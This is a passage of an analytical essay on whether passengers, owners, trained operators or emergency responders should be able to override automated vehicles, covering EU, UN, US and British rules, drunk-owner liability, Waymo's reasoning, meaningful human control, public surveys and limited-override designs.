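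The Commission requires the ADS to give every occupant a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle slows to a stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. Waymo and Zoox offer a button for this as part of their service, but for vehicles approved under this regulation it is a legal requirement. Occupants must also be able to open the doors or use an emergency exit once the vehicle has stopped.

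When a passenger requests a stop, the vehicle may brake gently. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, its combined acceleration should normally stay below 2.4 m/s². At that rate, a shuttle needs about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The system may brake harder in an emergency, but it would have to identify the passenger's request as an emergency.

The vehicle may start moving again only after the system's own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. This rule doesn't fully solve the problem of restarting, because the system can check that a sensor works again but can't easily tell whether two passengers have stopped fighting. Where the service relies on remote operators, the Commission requires cameras that show them the inside of the vehicle, so that a person can make this judgment.

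#### Touching controls without permission

The manufacturer must describe how the vehicle is protected against "simple unauthorised activation/operation and interventions". The performance requirements in the 2022 text set no force or duration for an occupant's push on the steering wheel. They also leave the manufacturer to decide whether the vehicle ignores the push or stops, as with valet parking.

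The regulation requires the vehicle to log each deactivation, each input from a remote operator and the start of each minimal risk manoeuvre, with the reason where appropriate. It doesn't require a separate entry when an occupant turns the wheel without effect. Regulation 157, by contrast, requires the recorder to log a suppressed input. An investigator may want this entry more for a driverless shuttle, where nobody else could have noticed the attempt.

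#### Six kilometres per hour

The low-speed manual mode comes closest to letting an untrained person rescue a stranded vehicle. The 2022 text refers only to "the person driving the vehicle" and leaves the rest to the manufacturer's safety concept, though national law would presumably still require a licence. Unless the ADS has failed, it must keep detecting obstacles and help the person stop before hitting one. The person may also drive by remote control from outside the vehicle, within 10 metres and in sight of it.

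A manual mode limited to 6 km/h would work well in a car park, where pressing the wrong pedal at that speed does little harm. It would have been much less useful on Wuhan's elevated ring road. Moving a car 20 metres at 6 km/h takes 12 seconds, and a lorry at 80 km/h covers 267 metres in that time. A manufacturer that wants a faster manual mode has to get the vehicle approved as dual-mode, with a proper driver's seat.

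Type approval governs how the vehicle is built, but each member state still decides whether and how the vehicle may operate on its roads, and therefore what qualifications operators need.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The global rules that the UN forum voted on in June 2026 consist of two instruments with matching requirements but different legal status.

UN Regulation 185 is still a draft. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose member countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, which opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of them object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day. The agreement has 62 parties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so at least 13 would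 have to object to block it. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

The June vote established the Global Technical Regulation, now number 26, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. The regulation doesn't bind carmakers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law, and a country that decides it can't must tell the UN forum why.

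#### Users of two types of feature

Both instruments distinguish features that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from features that don't (ADSF-2). SAE International points out that a vehicle with an ADSF-2 feature may still carry human users. A licensed owner behind the wheel of such a car is not its fallback user, and the system can't rely on that person in an emergency.

An ADSF-1 system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle security company. If nobody responds, the vehicle must reach what the new rules call a mitigated risk condition. The check includes where the user is looking. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, defines the relevant area as the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature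 and the situation, looking at just one of these could be enough, so a user who had looked only at the instrument display could be judged ready to drive without having seen the road.

The rules on deactivation are the least settled. In May 2026, a month before the vote, the drafting group listed deactivation among the existing items that needed amendment or improvement, along with the change from an ADS to driver assistance. In October, Canada and others made their proposals on failed handovers and on users who press the off switch while unavailable to drive. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments.

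The UN framework is also less prescriptive than Regulation 157. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would have to argue that its choice poses no unreasonable risk, whether or not it lets passengers override the system.

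#### Permission to disable the brake pedal

Drafters were already dealing with disabled controls in 2025. One proposal was to amend the provision on "suppression of controls" in UNECE's consolidated draft, *ADS* (2025), and another concerned the state of the vehicle's controls. The older UN regulations were another obstacle because they assumed that someone was using a wheel and pedals. In June 2026 the UN forum amended about 90 of them so that they still apply to automated vehicles, including those with no driver controls. Carmakers and their suppliers had proposed such a change to the steering rules in Regulation 79.

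A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers disable the braking controls while an automated feature is active. Judging by its contents, it would amend Regulation 13, which covers heavy vehicles such as buses and lorries. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists a supplement to that regulation among the proposals for the June session. Cars have a separate braking regulation, 13-H, so the proposal doesn't settle whether a robotaxi's brake pedal may be disabled.

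The amendment allows the brake pedal to be disabled during automated driving but does not require it. A vehicle that people can also drive by hand must pass its brake tests in manual mode, so the pedal has to work properly whenever a person is driving. Still, the amendment ends the old assumption that pressing the brake must always slow the vehicle. A bus company could lawfully have a pedal that does nothing when a passenger reaches over and presses it. A passenger who saw a real danger would then need another control, such as a stop button.

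### The United States

The United States is not a party to the 1968 convention. The federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while the states decide who may drive them.

Federal safety standards were written for cars with drivers. The brake standard for passenger cars, for example, requires a foot control. NHTSA adapted its crash protection standards to cars without steering wheels in 2022, and in September 2025 it announced plans to propose three more rule changes in 2026, on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lights. Until the standards change, a company whose car doesn't comply can apply for an exemption, normally for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. A bill before the House of Representatives in early 2026 would have raised that limit to 90,000.

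These measures address whether a car must have manual controls, but not who may use them. That depends first on whom a state regards as the operator, which varies by state.

| State | Operator while the system is driving |
|---|---|
| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the system to engage |
| Florida | The system itself, unless the context requires otherwise |
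| Texas (2017 law) | The owner of the system, for the purpose of traffic law |

A private owner who tells the car to drive home and then falls asleep in the back seat would legally be the operator in California and Texas, but generally not in Florida.

California's 2012 statute also contains one of the clearest legal requirements for an override. The vehicle must let its operator take control in several ways, including through the brake, the accelerator and the steering wheel, and must alert the operator that the system has disengaged. The legislators evidently had in mind someone sitting behind the wheel, but the state's later rules for driverless vehicles allow services like Waymo's, in which nobody sits in the driver's seat.

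During testing, California allows only trained people to take control. A company that tests with a person behind the wheel must use a licensed employee or contractor who has a good driving record and has completed its training programme. The buyer of a finished car needs only an ordinary licence to take control.

### Police officers and firefighters

Emergency responders need some authority over a vehicle that nobody inside can drive. Lawmakers have mostly given them a way to reach the company, which then decides what the vehicle does. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies that run driverless cars to staff an emergency telephone line at all times and fit each car with a two-way voice link. Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to pass on the instruction. A car at 40 km/h can travel 1.3 km in that time, so the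 order is better at keeping distant cars away from a fire scene than at stopping one that is already turning into the street.

The EU's 2022 regulation takes a similar approach. It requires that police officers be able to tell whether a dual-mode vehicle is in manual or automated mode, and that a remote operator, if there is one, be able to open a power-operated door.

The UN drafters have considered British draft guidance that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, would let manufacturers meet their duty to follow officials' instructions by means outside the ADS, including remote intervention or letting the official drive. In a car with a fallback user, the system could hand over to that person instead. The guidance creates no new obligations, so an officer would have no right to drive unless the manufacturer chose to allow it.

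This would make a police officer an odd exception to any rule that only trained operators may drive. Officers have licences and often advanced driving training, but few have practised with any given company's car. Waymo's procedure partly makes up for that by requiring staff to authorise manual mode. This takes about a minute, which a responder may not have.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge". This is someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it, while an authorised feature designed for such a person is engaged. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

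The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If it runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible. The user-in-charge must still meet a driver's other legal duties, such as having insurance, making sure children wear seat belts and being fit to drive. The immunity ends if the car issues a takeover request and the person fails to take over within the time allowed.

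An override removes the immunity too, because a person who is controlling the car no longer meets the definition. The threshold that engineers set for a push on the wheel therefore affects who is legally responsible. A startled user would not know whether their push had exceeded it. If they apply 4 N·m and the threshold is 5 N·m, the system is still driving and they are still immune. If the threshold is 3 N·m, they have become the driver and may have to answer for hitting a motorcyclist in the next lane.

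Some features need no user-in-charge. A licensed operator, which is a company, must then oversee the journey, and the people in the car are passengers. A person's duties under the Act therefore depend on what the feature was authorised to do as well as on where the person sits.

### An intoxicated owner going home

Suppose the owner of a private Level 4 car leaves a party well over the alcohol limit, sits in the driver's seat, selects "home" and touches nothing else. The wheel and pedals work, and using them would override the system. On the way, another driver runs into the car, and the police find the drunk owner behind the wheel.

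The owner hasn't driven in any ordinary sense, but many American states punish a drunk person for being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle as well as for driving it. Florida's standard jury instruction defines this as being in the vehicle and having the capability to operate it, whether or not the person is operating it at the time. Courts developed such rules for people found asleep in parked cars with the keys in reach, so police could step in before they woke up and drove off.

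The owner has that capability, because one push on the wheel would override the system. A prosecutor would argue that a working override puts the owner in the same position as the sleeper with the keys. The defence would reply that under Florida law the system is the operator while it is engaged. That is a good answer to a charge of driving but a weaker one to a charge of physical control, since the sleeper wasn't operating anything either. Both arguments are possible because the statute makes an exception where "the context otherwise requires".

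The result would be perverse if the car was the safest way for the owner to get home. But the prosecutor's worry is reasonable, because a drunk person within reach of working controls may grab the wheel in fright, or take over if the car seems too slow.

William Widen, a law professor, and Marilyn Wolf, a computer engineer, propose a mode that locks the controls for the trip. The owner would then lack the ability to drive, on which the charge depends. The proposal treats the law as a design requirement. A feature that engineers added for safety can make a car legally unsuitable for carrying a drunk owner, even if the car is technically able to do so.

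The lock has this effect only if the owner it protects can't cancel it. An owner who can turn it off from a menu can still drive. A rule like the EU's, which allows a change of mode only at a standstill, isn't enough by itself, because the owner could ask the car to stop, switch to manual and drive away. The lock would need to last until the car had parked at its destination, and preferably until the owner had passed a breath test. The car should also record and display the lock so that a police officer at the roadside can check it.

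A stop button ought to keep working when the driving controls are locked, since the person who presses it isn't driving. Legislators would still be wise to settle the point, because a cautious manufacturer might otherwise leave the button out for fear that a court would count it as control.

British law leads to a similar design for different reasons. If the car's automated feature needs a user-in-charge, an owner in the driver's seat has to be fit to drive and commits an offence by being drunk. If the feature doesn't need one, the owner isn't a user-in-charge, but an older offence of being "in charge" of a vehicle while over the limit might still apply. Owners have a defence to that offence if they can prove there was no likelihood of their driving before they were sober, and locked controls would be excellent evidence of this.

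| Vehicle and occupant | Florida | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, driver's seat | Driving | Driving |
| Level 3, driver's seat | Probably in physical control | User-in-charge, and unfit |
| Level 4 with live controls, driver's seat | At risk of prosecution | Depends on the feature; at risk in either case |
| Level 4 with locked controls | Strong defence | Strong defence if the feature needs no user-in-charge |
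| Robotaxi, back seat | Passenger | Passenger |

These are interpretations of the rules, since courts have rarely had to apply them to cars without a human driver. Moving to the back seat of a private car with working controls may help the owner less than it seems, because the owner could climb forward again. The possibility of such a charge may also give Waymo a legal reason to keep riders out of the driver's seat, in addition to the risk that they will touch something.

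Locking the controls also prevents a sober passenger from moving the car if it loses its connection and stops in the middle lane of a ring road. A manufacturer could let remote staff or the police release the controls to a named, sober person, but a release that depends on a network would fail in an outage like Wuhan's. An offline release would need a way to identify the person and check whether they had been drinking.

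## The argument for restricting override to trained operators

In October 2017, John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, explained why the company had stopped developing cars that hand over the driving to their occupants. Dave (2017), in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*, reports that videos from test cars in 2013, two years before Krafcik joined, showed Google employees napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). Krafcik said it was hard for them to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness". The company had made the decision several years earlier, within a couple of days of the napping incident.

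### What Google saw and what it concluded

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes such a test, dating it to autumn 2012. Google employees from outside the project drove a Lexus onto the freeway, settled into one lane and switched on the automation for that part of their commute. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew they were on camera. They liked the car, and one woman said she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But another volunteer, at 65 mph (105 km/h), turned round and searched the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that two former Google engineers described people climbing into the back seat, and even out of an open window.

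Waymo observed that people stopped watching the road and inferred that they couldn't take over safely. The inference is reasonable, but neither Krafcik nor Waymo described a takeover that went wrong. For evidence on takeovers, Waymo cited other people's research. Drivers in a Virginia Tech study needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and some in an NHTSA study took up to 17 seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels almost 500 metres.

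The test is also weaker evidence against Level 3 than it looks. Waymo's *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017) calls the 2012 system Level 3, but the volunteers had to watch the road throughout, as a Level 2 driver must. They failed at supervising the system, whereas a Level 3 fallback user's job is to take over when the system requests it.

In its 2017 report, Waymo described avoiding the "handoff problem" as only part of the reason for building fully self-driving cars. It also wanted to carry people who can't drive.

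A car that never needs a human to drive could still let its occupants take control, for example with a working brake pedal. Waymo instead gave its passengers buttons to start the ride, pull over, unlock the doors and call for help, according to Nextgov's *These Driverless Cars Won't Rely on You in An Emergency*. The sleepy commuters don't by themselves justify withholding driving controls.

### Five premises and two conclusions

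The full argument needs five premises.

| Premise | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 1. Within its operating conditions, the system drives at least as safely as the occupant would | Passengers can add little by intervening |
| 2. Occupants' interventions are often mistaken, late or accidental | Passengers can do harm by intervening |
| 3. The company can't know that a passenger is sober, awake, licensed and well-meaning | One rule for all passengers, with no exception for the good drivers among them |
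| 4. Stop requests, exits and remote help meet passengers' legitimate needs | Excluding passengers costs them little |
| 5. Trained operators intervene better | Operators may take control |

The first four premises support keeping passengers away from the controls, but only the fifth supports letting trained operators use them. Someone who accepted only the first four could just as well remove the steering wheel, as Tesla has done in the Cybercab.

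The fifth is too weak as it stands, because operators could intervene better than passengers and still cause more crashes than they prevent. Giving operators control is justified only if they meet the break-even condition, which becomes harder as the system makes fewer errors. Improvements in the technology therefore strengthen the argument for excluding passengers and weaken the one for admitting operators.

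Waymo decides who may take control based on role rather than skill. It states in its driverless application that when the system is engaged in a driverless vehicle, everyone on board, including Waymo employees, is a passenger only. A test driver riding home in a driverless car therefore has no more control over it than any other passenger.

### Objections to the premises

#### Rare failures

The first premise is about average crash rates, which vary by city. In the IIHS analysis of crashes up to 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco, according to The Drive's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers*. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

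Passengers would intervene when something looked wrong, not at average moments. In November 2026, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Almost any adult on board would have judged the situation better than the system did, whatever its record over 270 million miles.

Supporters of the restriction reply that things often look wrong when they aren't, and a frightened passenger can't tell the difference. This seems convincing for split-second decisions, but less so when the error lasts long enough for somebody to look twice, as when a car drives slowly towards a row of cones. Even then, there is usually time to press a stop button, so the objection is a better argument for making the button work quickly than for letting passengers steer.

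#### Lost connections

Nearly all the evidence for the second premise comes from people acting in a hurry, but some of the passengers whose robotaxis stopped in Wuhan had plenty of time to find the pedals and check the mirrors.

Defenders of the restriction can reply that pulling away into fast traffic is dangerous. That danger exists on an elevated ring road but not on a quiet side street, so the second premise doesn't apply to every stationary car. It is a good reason to keep passengers from taking over a moving car, but it doesn't settle whether they should be able to drive one that has stopped and can't get help.

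#### Consent to risk

If the third premise were enough to keep people from driving, it would rule out car rental too. A rental company checks a customer's licence but doesn't know whether the customer will be sober tomorrow night, and nobody thinks it should therefore stop renting out cars. A licensed adult who accepts the risks of driving might fairly ask why a robotaxi company won't accept a licence as a rental company does.

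Consent, however, covers only the person who gives it. The other passengers and the motorcyclist in the next lane haven't agreed to the risk. That is also true of car rental, but a rental customer has to drive to use the car, whereas a robotaxi passenger can get home without driving. Letting the passenger drive therefore puts other people at the same risk for much less benefit. Robotaxis also attract people who shouldn't drive, because they have been drinking, are exhausted or never had a licence. A company that checks the account holder's licence still knows nothing about the friend who climbs into the front.

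#### Physical threats

The fourth premise failed during the attack in San Francisco, when support staff wouldn't direct the Waymo away. It can also fail when a lost connection cuts off remote help.

Letting trained staff authorise the system to drive away would be a better remedy than a steering wheel, which the attacker could also have used. But it works only if staff answer and are allowed to act.

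Unlike the other premises, the fourth is one the company can make true by spending money on staff, exits that work without power, and cars that move themselves out of traffic when they lose contact. It seems reasonable to let a company exclude passengers from control only if it has done so, and a company that lets 20 calls go unanswered has a weak case for locking the wheel.

#### Absent and inattentive operators

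Trained operators can be inattentive, as in the Tempe crash. A driverless car has no operator on board, and Waymo's remote staff can move a stuck car only very slowly. If only trained operators may take control, then nobody can do so on an ordinary robotaxi ride while the car is moving fast.

Defenders of the rule should openly accept that it allows a car to have no operator when the system makes so few errors that even a good operator would prevent barely as many as they caused. If the system still makes errors that a watchful person would catch, the rule requires an operator in the car, as when Waymo returned to freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

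An employer can take steps against inattention. Waymo (2020) describes testing its drivers' reaction times when they arrive at work, sounding alerts when they close their eyes or look away from the road, and giving them tasks during the drive to break up the monotony. After a car switches to manual mode, another alert sounds to make sure the driver intended the switch. A company can also use counterfactual simulation, which Google (2016) described running after every test-driver takeover, to tell operators when they intervened needlessly. Few passengers would accept the tests, and a passenger who grabbed the wheel would rarely learn whether it had helped.

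### Whose car is it?

Some people would object to the restriction even if it prevented crashes, because they don't want to sit in a machine they can't overrule. The chair of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, said the commission's guidelines took account of individual self-determination as well as safety and human dignity, according to Hunton's *Germany Issues Ethics Report on Automated and Connected Cars*. One member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, argued that nobody should be forced to give up control of their car, Just Auto reports.

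The objection to restricting override is stronger when the person owns the car. An owner who bought a car with a steering wheel has a real complaint if the manufacturer makes the wheel useless. A robotaxi passenger, however, has given up no more control than a taxi passenger, who also has no right to grab the wheel.

But a taxi passenger can shout "Stop, there's a child!" and expect the driver to listen. Respecting a passenger's autonomy in a robotaxi probably means that their wishes and warnings should also affect what the car does. The passenger doesn't need a steering wheel for that, but does need more than a recorded voice in response.

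### A duty to intervene

If occupants could take control, would they be to blame when they didn't? Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider a duty to watch the road and step in when necessary. They assume that automated cars already crash less than the average driver, and they reason as follows:

1. If such a duty saves lives, there is a strong moral case for it. They imagine cars that reduce accidents by 15%, with watchful users reducing deaths by a further 15%.
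2. The duty can apply only where the person could reasonably have foreseen the danger and reacted in time.
3. As cars improve, such cases become rare. People will struggle to spot the few situations that the car can't handle, or to stay alert for them, and they may override it when there was no danger.
4. If people typically can't prevent these crashes, blaming them is false. A state that publicly holds someone responsible for a death they had no real chance to prevent defames them.

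The third step is empirical, and their figures make it plausible. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million km between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car has one every 2 million km, an owner who drives 15,000 km a year would have to stay alert for an average of 133 years before encountering one.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore accept the duty only as an interim arrangement. Even during that period, the duty would prevent people from taking a nap, riding home drunk or sending the car to park itself, and blind people couldn't use the car at all. Afterwards, they prefer that all users share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. They reject blaming the individual whose car happens to crash, because that person acted no differently from other users.

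This argument is about duty, and a person can have a right to do something without a duty to do it. For example, a passer-by may jump into a river to save a stranger but doesn't have to. The comparison is imperfect because the passer-by risks only their own life, while a passenger who swerves risks other people's lives.

Giving passengers a working brake pedal can also give them a duty that nobody intended. After a fatal crash, somebody will ask why the passenger didn't brake. The passenger may have had half a second to react and no idea that anything was wrong, but the pedal makes the accusation sound plausible. A passenger with no controls can't be accused of failing to brake. People usually raise moral responsibility as a reason to include an override, but it is also a reason to leave one out.

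### Meaningful human control

A more demanding objection is that somebody has to be in control of a machine that can kill, and that a car full of passengers who can't intervene doesn't meet this condition. The idea of "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical basis with two conditions:

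- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, as *Meaningful human control* (2021) puts it.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace responsibility for what the system does to at least one human.

Neither condition requires a steering wheel. A car without pedals could meet both if it responded to the right reasons and somebody at the company understood it well enough to take responsibility for it. The Uber operator had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and full authority to use them, but still had almost no influence on what happened. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) likewise classifies manual override as one form of control among several. It pairs the override with a licensed safety driver, while other forms rely on remote operators or on the design of the system.

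The tracking condition helps decide what passengers need. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) distinguishes moral reasons (such as respecting regulations) from strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering) ones. A robotaxi passenger's reasons are mostly strategic. If they want to get out, a "Pull over" button lets the car track that reason well. In the San Francisco attack, the car tracked one relevant reason, the safety of the man standing next to it, but not his victims' reason to get away. Better software or bolder support staff could have fixed this serious tracking failure.

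Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, work out the tracking condition for cars that either a person or the system can drive. A later critique, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of an action. A drunk passenger who is tired of sitting behind a lorry has a motive for overtaking it but not a good reason, and an unrestricted override would make the car follow the motive.

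Tracing is the harder condition for a driverless car to meet. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that control and responsibility could be spread among the government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. Without a driver, each of the others can still blame the rest. If passengers had an override, they could be blamed too, but they would often be the people least able to prevent the crash. It is fairer to name a responsible company in advance, as Britain's law does.

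### What people say they want

Most people want an override. In *Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Schoettle and Sivak (2016) asked 618 licensed American drivers whether a completely self-driving vehicle should still have a steering wheel and pedals, "or some other controls", so that a driver could take over if desired. 94.5% said yes, compared with 96.2% a year earlier. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report on a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026, in which three in four wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. The later survey included people who don't drive and asked a different question, so the lower figure needn't mean that demand has fallen.

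Experience doesn't seem to change this preference. In the 2026 survey, nearly 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. Yet the two groups were equally likely to want manual control, which suggests that people can trust the car and still want a way to override it.

Neither survey covered what people would give up for an override. In a 2016 poll on control and safety, just over half of respondents preferred full control of their vehicle even if that made the roads less safe, while 49% would cede some control for safer roads, according to MacRumors' *Public Skeptical of Self-Driving Cars Despite Race to Perfect Technology* (2016). Full control is much more than an emergency override, so the poll doesn't show how many people would trade safety for the override alone.

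Control is only part of why people are uneasy about driverless cars. In February 2026, 71% of American adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). But AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers were most comfortable with full automation in subways and trains, where passengers can never drive. Comfort with automated trains rose over the period, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars fell. The most common worry about fully automated cars was malfunction, with 80.6% of drivers very or extremely concerned about it in 2025.

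Some of the public's support is for operators, not passengers. In a poll that focused partly on Tesla's robotaxis, 84% opposed removing the driver or safety operator, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Respondents in these surveys were not asked whether they would want a stranger in the next seat to have an override too. Only 16% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents were comfortable even sharing a self-driving ride with strangers.

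These preferences are a good reason to give passengers a visible stop control that responds at once, but they aren't evidence that manual control would make anyone safer.

### The argument in four cases

| Person | Premise that fits worst | What the argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi rider | 4 | No driving while the car is moving, if stopping and help work |
| Licensed owner in their own car | 3 | Conditions on taking control, but not a ban |
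| Fallback user | 1 | No ban, because the system needs this person |
| Sleeping passenger | 4 | Ignoring the controls, with help that doesn't wait for a request |

The argument fits robotaxi riders best. The company knows little about them, they haven't practised taking control, and they chose a service in which they don't drive. If a rider presses the brake pedal, the car should treat it as an urgent request to stop and do the steering itself.

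The *licensed owner* is harder to exclude. The manufacturer can find out who they are, the car can learn to recognise them, and they may drive it by hand every week. They may also have no support team to call, which weakens the fourth premise. The second premise still applies, because an owner who looks up from a book is no better prepared than anyone else, but that is a reason to set conditions, such as a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road, rather than to reserve control for professionals. The fifth premise doesn't require training to be part of a job, so if training is what makes interventions better, owners could take a course.

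The first premise does not hold for a *fallback user*, because the system is designed to ask for help when it is about to leave the conditions in which it drives well. A literal rule that only trained operators may take control would either ban Drive Pilot or require every buyer to be trained. One could defend that, and Waymo's decision not to build cars that rely on a fallback user is a version of it. But Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection to blaming occupants is much weaker here, since they see no problem with a duty to intervene when the car gives a timely warning.

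A fallback user watching a film between takeover requests is much more like a passenger. UN Regulation 157 sensibly makes the override threshold depend partly on whether the person is attentive.

The simplest case for suppressing a passenger's inputs is when the passenger is asleep, because a sleeping person whose knee bumps the wheel isn't trying to steer. Waking is more dangerous, because somebody who wakes with a start and sees headlights may grab the wheel before they remember where they are. The car therefore shouldn't accept an input merely because the passenger's eyes are open. A person who has just woken up presumably takes even longer than other drivers to regain situation awareness.

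Sleeping passengers can't ask for help, however. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home in Los Angeles when, as he remembers it, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. He was only asleep, but somebody who has collapsed can look much the same. Remote staff therefore have to check on these passengers without being asked, and be able to tell whether they are asleep or have collapsed.

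### Designs in between

#### Control only at a standstill

A standstill rule like the EU's would let a passenger take over a car that is stuck in a car park or on a side street, without letting anyone take the wheel while the car is moving.

But a stopped car isn't always a calm place, as the San Francisco attack showed. For robotaxis, it would be safer to combine the standstill rule with a walking-pace speed limit and working obstacle detection. Owners could reasonably have full manual control once the car has stopped, unless they have locked manual control for that trip because they are drunk.

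#### Permission after a fitness check

A car could ask for a licence, a breath sample and a quick reaction test, much like the one Waymo gives its drivers, before it makes the controls available. Such a check would catch many unfit people, but robotaxis carry so many passengers that even a good one would miss a lot. If one passenger in five is unfit to drive and the check wrongly passes 2% of those, then 450,000 rides a week with one passenger each would put 1,800 unfit people within reach of working controls every week. (The two percentages are invented.)

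The check also doesn't measure everything that matters. Google's volunteers were commuters who had driven themselves to the freeway, and most would presumably have passed it, but they then took naps. A fitness check before the trip has to be combined with a check of attention at the moment of the override.

Restricting override to trained operators makes more sense for a privately owned car, where the same few people use the car every day and the owner has a reason to accept the inconvenience.

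#### Inputs within safe limits

The car could also accept a passenger's input but limit its effect. It might let the passenger brake as hard as the traffic behind allows, or move a little to one side within the lane, but not steer into an occupied lane.

In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested a related idea in which a person drives and the car overrides them to prevent an accident. Their 24 participants drove a simulator. On one route, the car braked and steered to avoid a speeding police car. On another, it braked hard and turned left only to save the driver a detour. Participants found the second override more demanding, with average workload scores of 52 to 58 out of 100 compared with 38 to 39, but they had been writing a message on a phone at the time. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that such a system affects the driver's self-determination. A passenger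 with limited controls, by contrast, gains some influence they would otherwise lack.

The difficulty is in setting the limits. Take braking. If two cars are travelling at the same speed *v* with a gap *d* between them, and the driver behind reacts after time *t* and brakes at *b*, the hardest braking that avoids a rear-end collision is

a = v² / [2 × (v·t + v²/2b − d)]

as long as the front car stops first. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² behind, a 20-metre gap allows the front car to brake at 5.7 m/s². A 12-metre gap allows only 3.9 m/s².

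Suppose a passenger brakes for a child 20 metres ahead whom the system hasn't detected. Because another car is 12 metres behind, the system limits the braking to 3.9 m/s², and the passenger's car hits the child at about 22 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it after 12 metres, short of the child, but the car behind would have run into the passenger's car at about 45 km/h.

Most people would probably choose the harder braking if the child is real, but if the passenger has mistaken a shadow for a child, it causes a serious crash needlessly. The right limit therefore depends on how often passengers are right when they brake hard and the system detects no hazard. Nobody has published that number, but a company could start collecting it with pedals that record when frightened passengers press them but don't brake the car.
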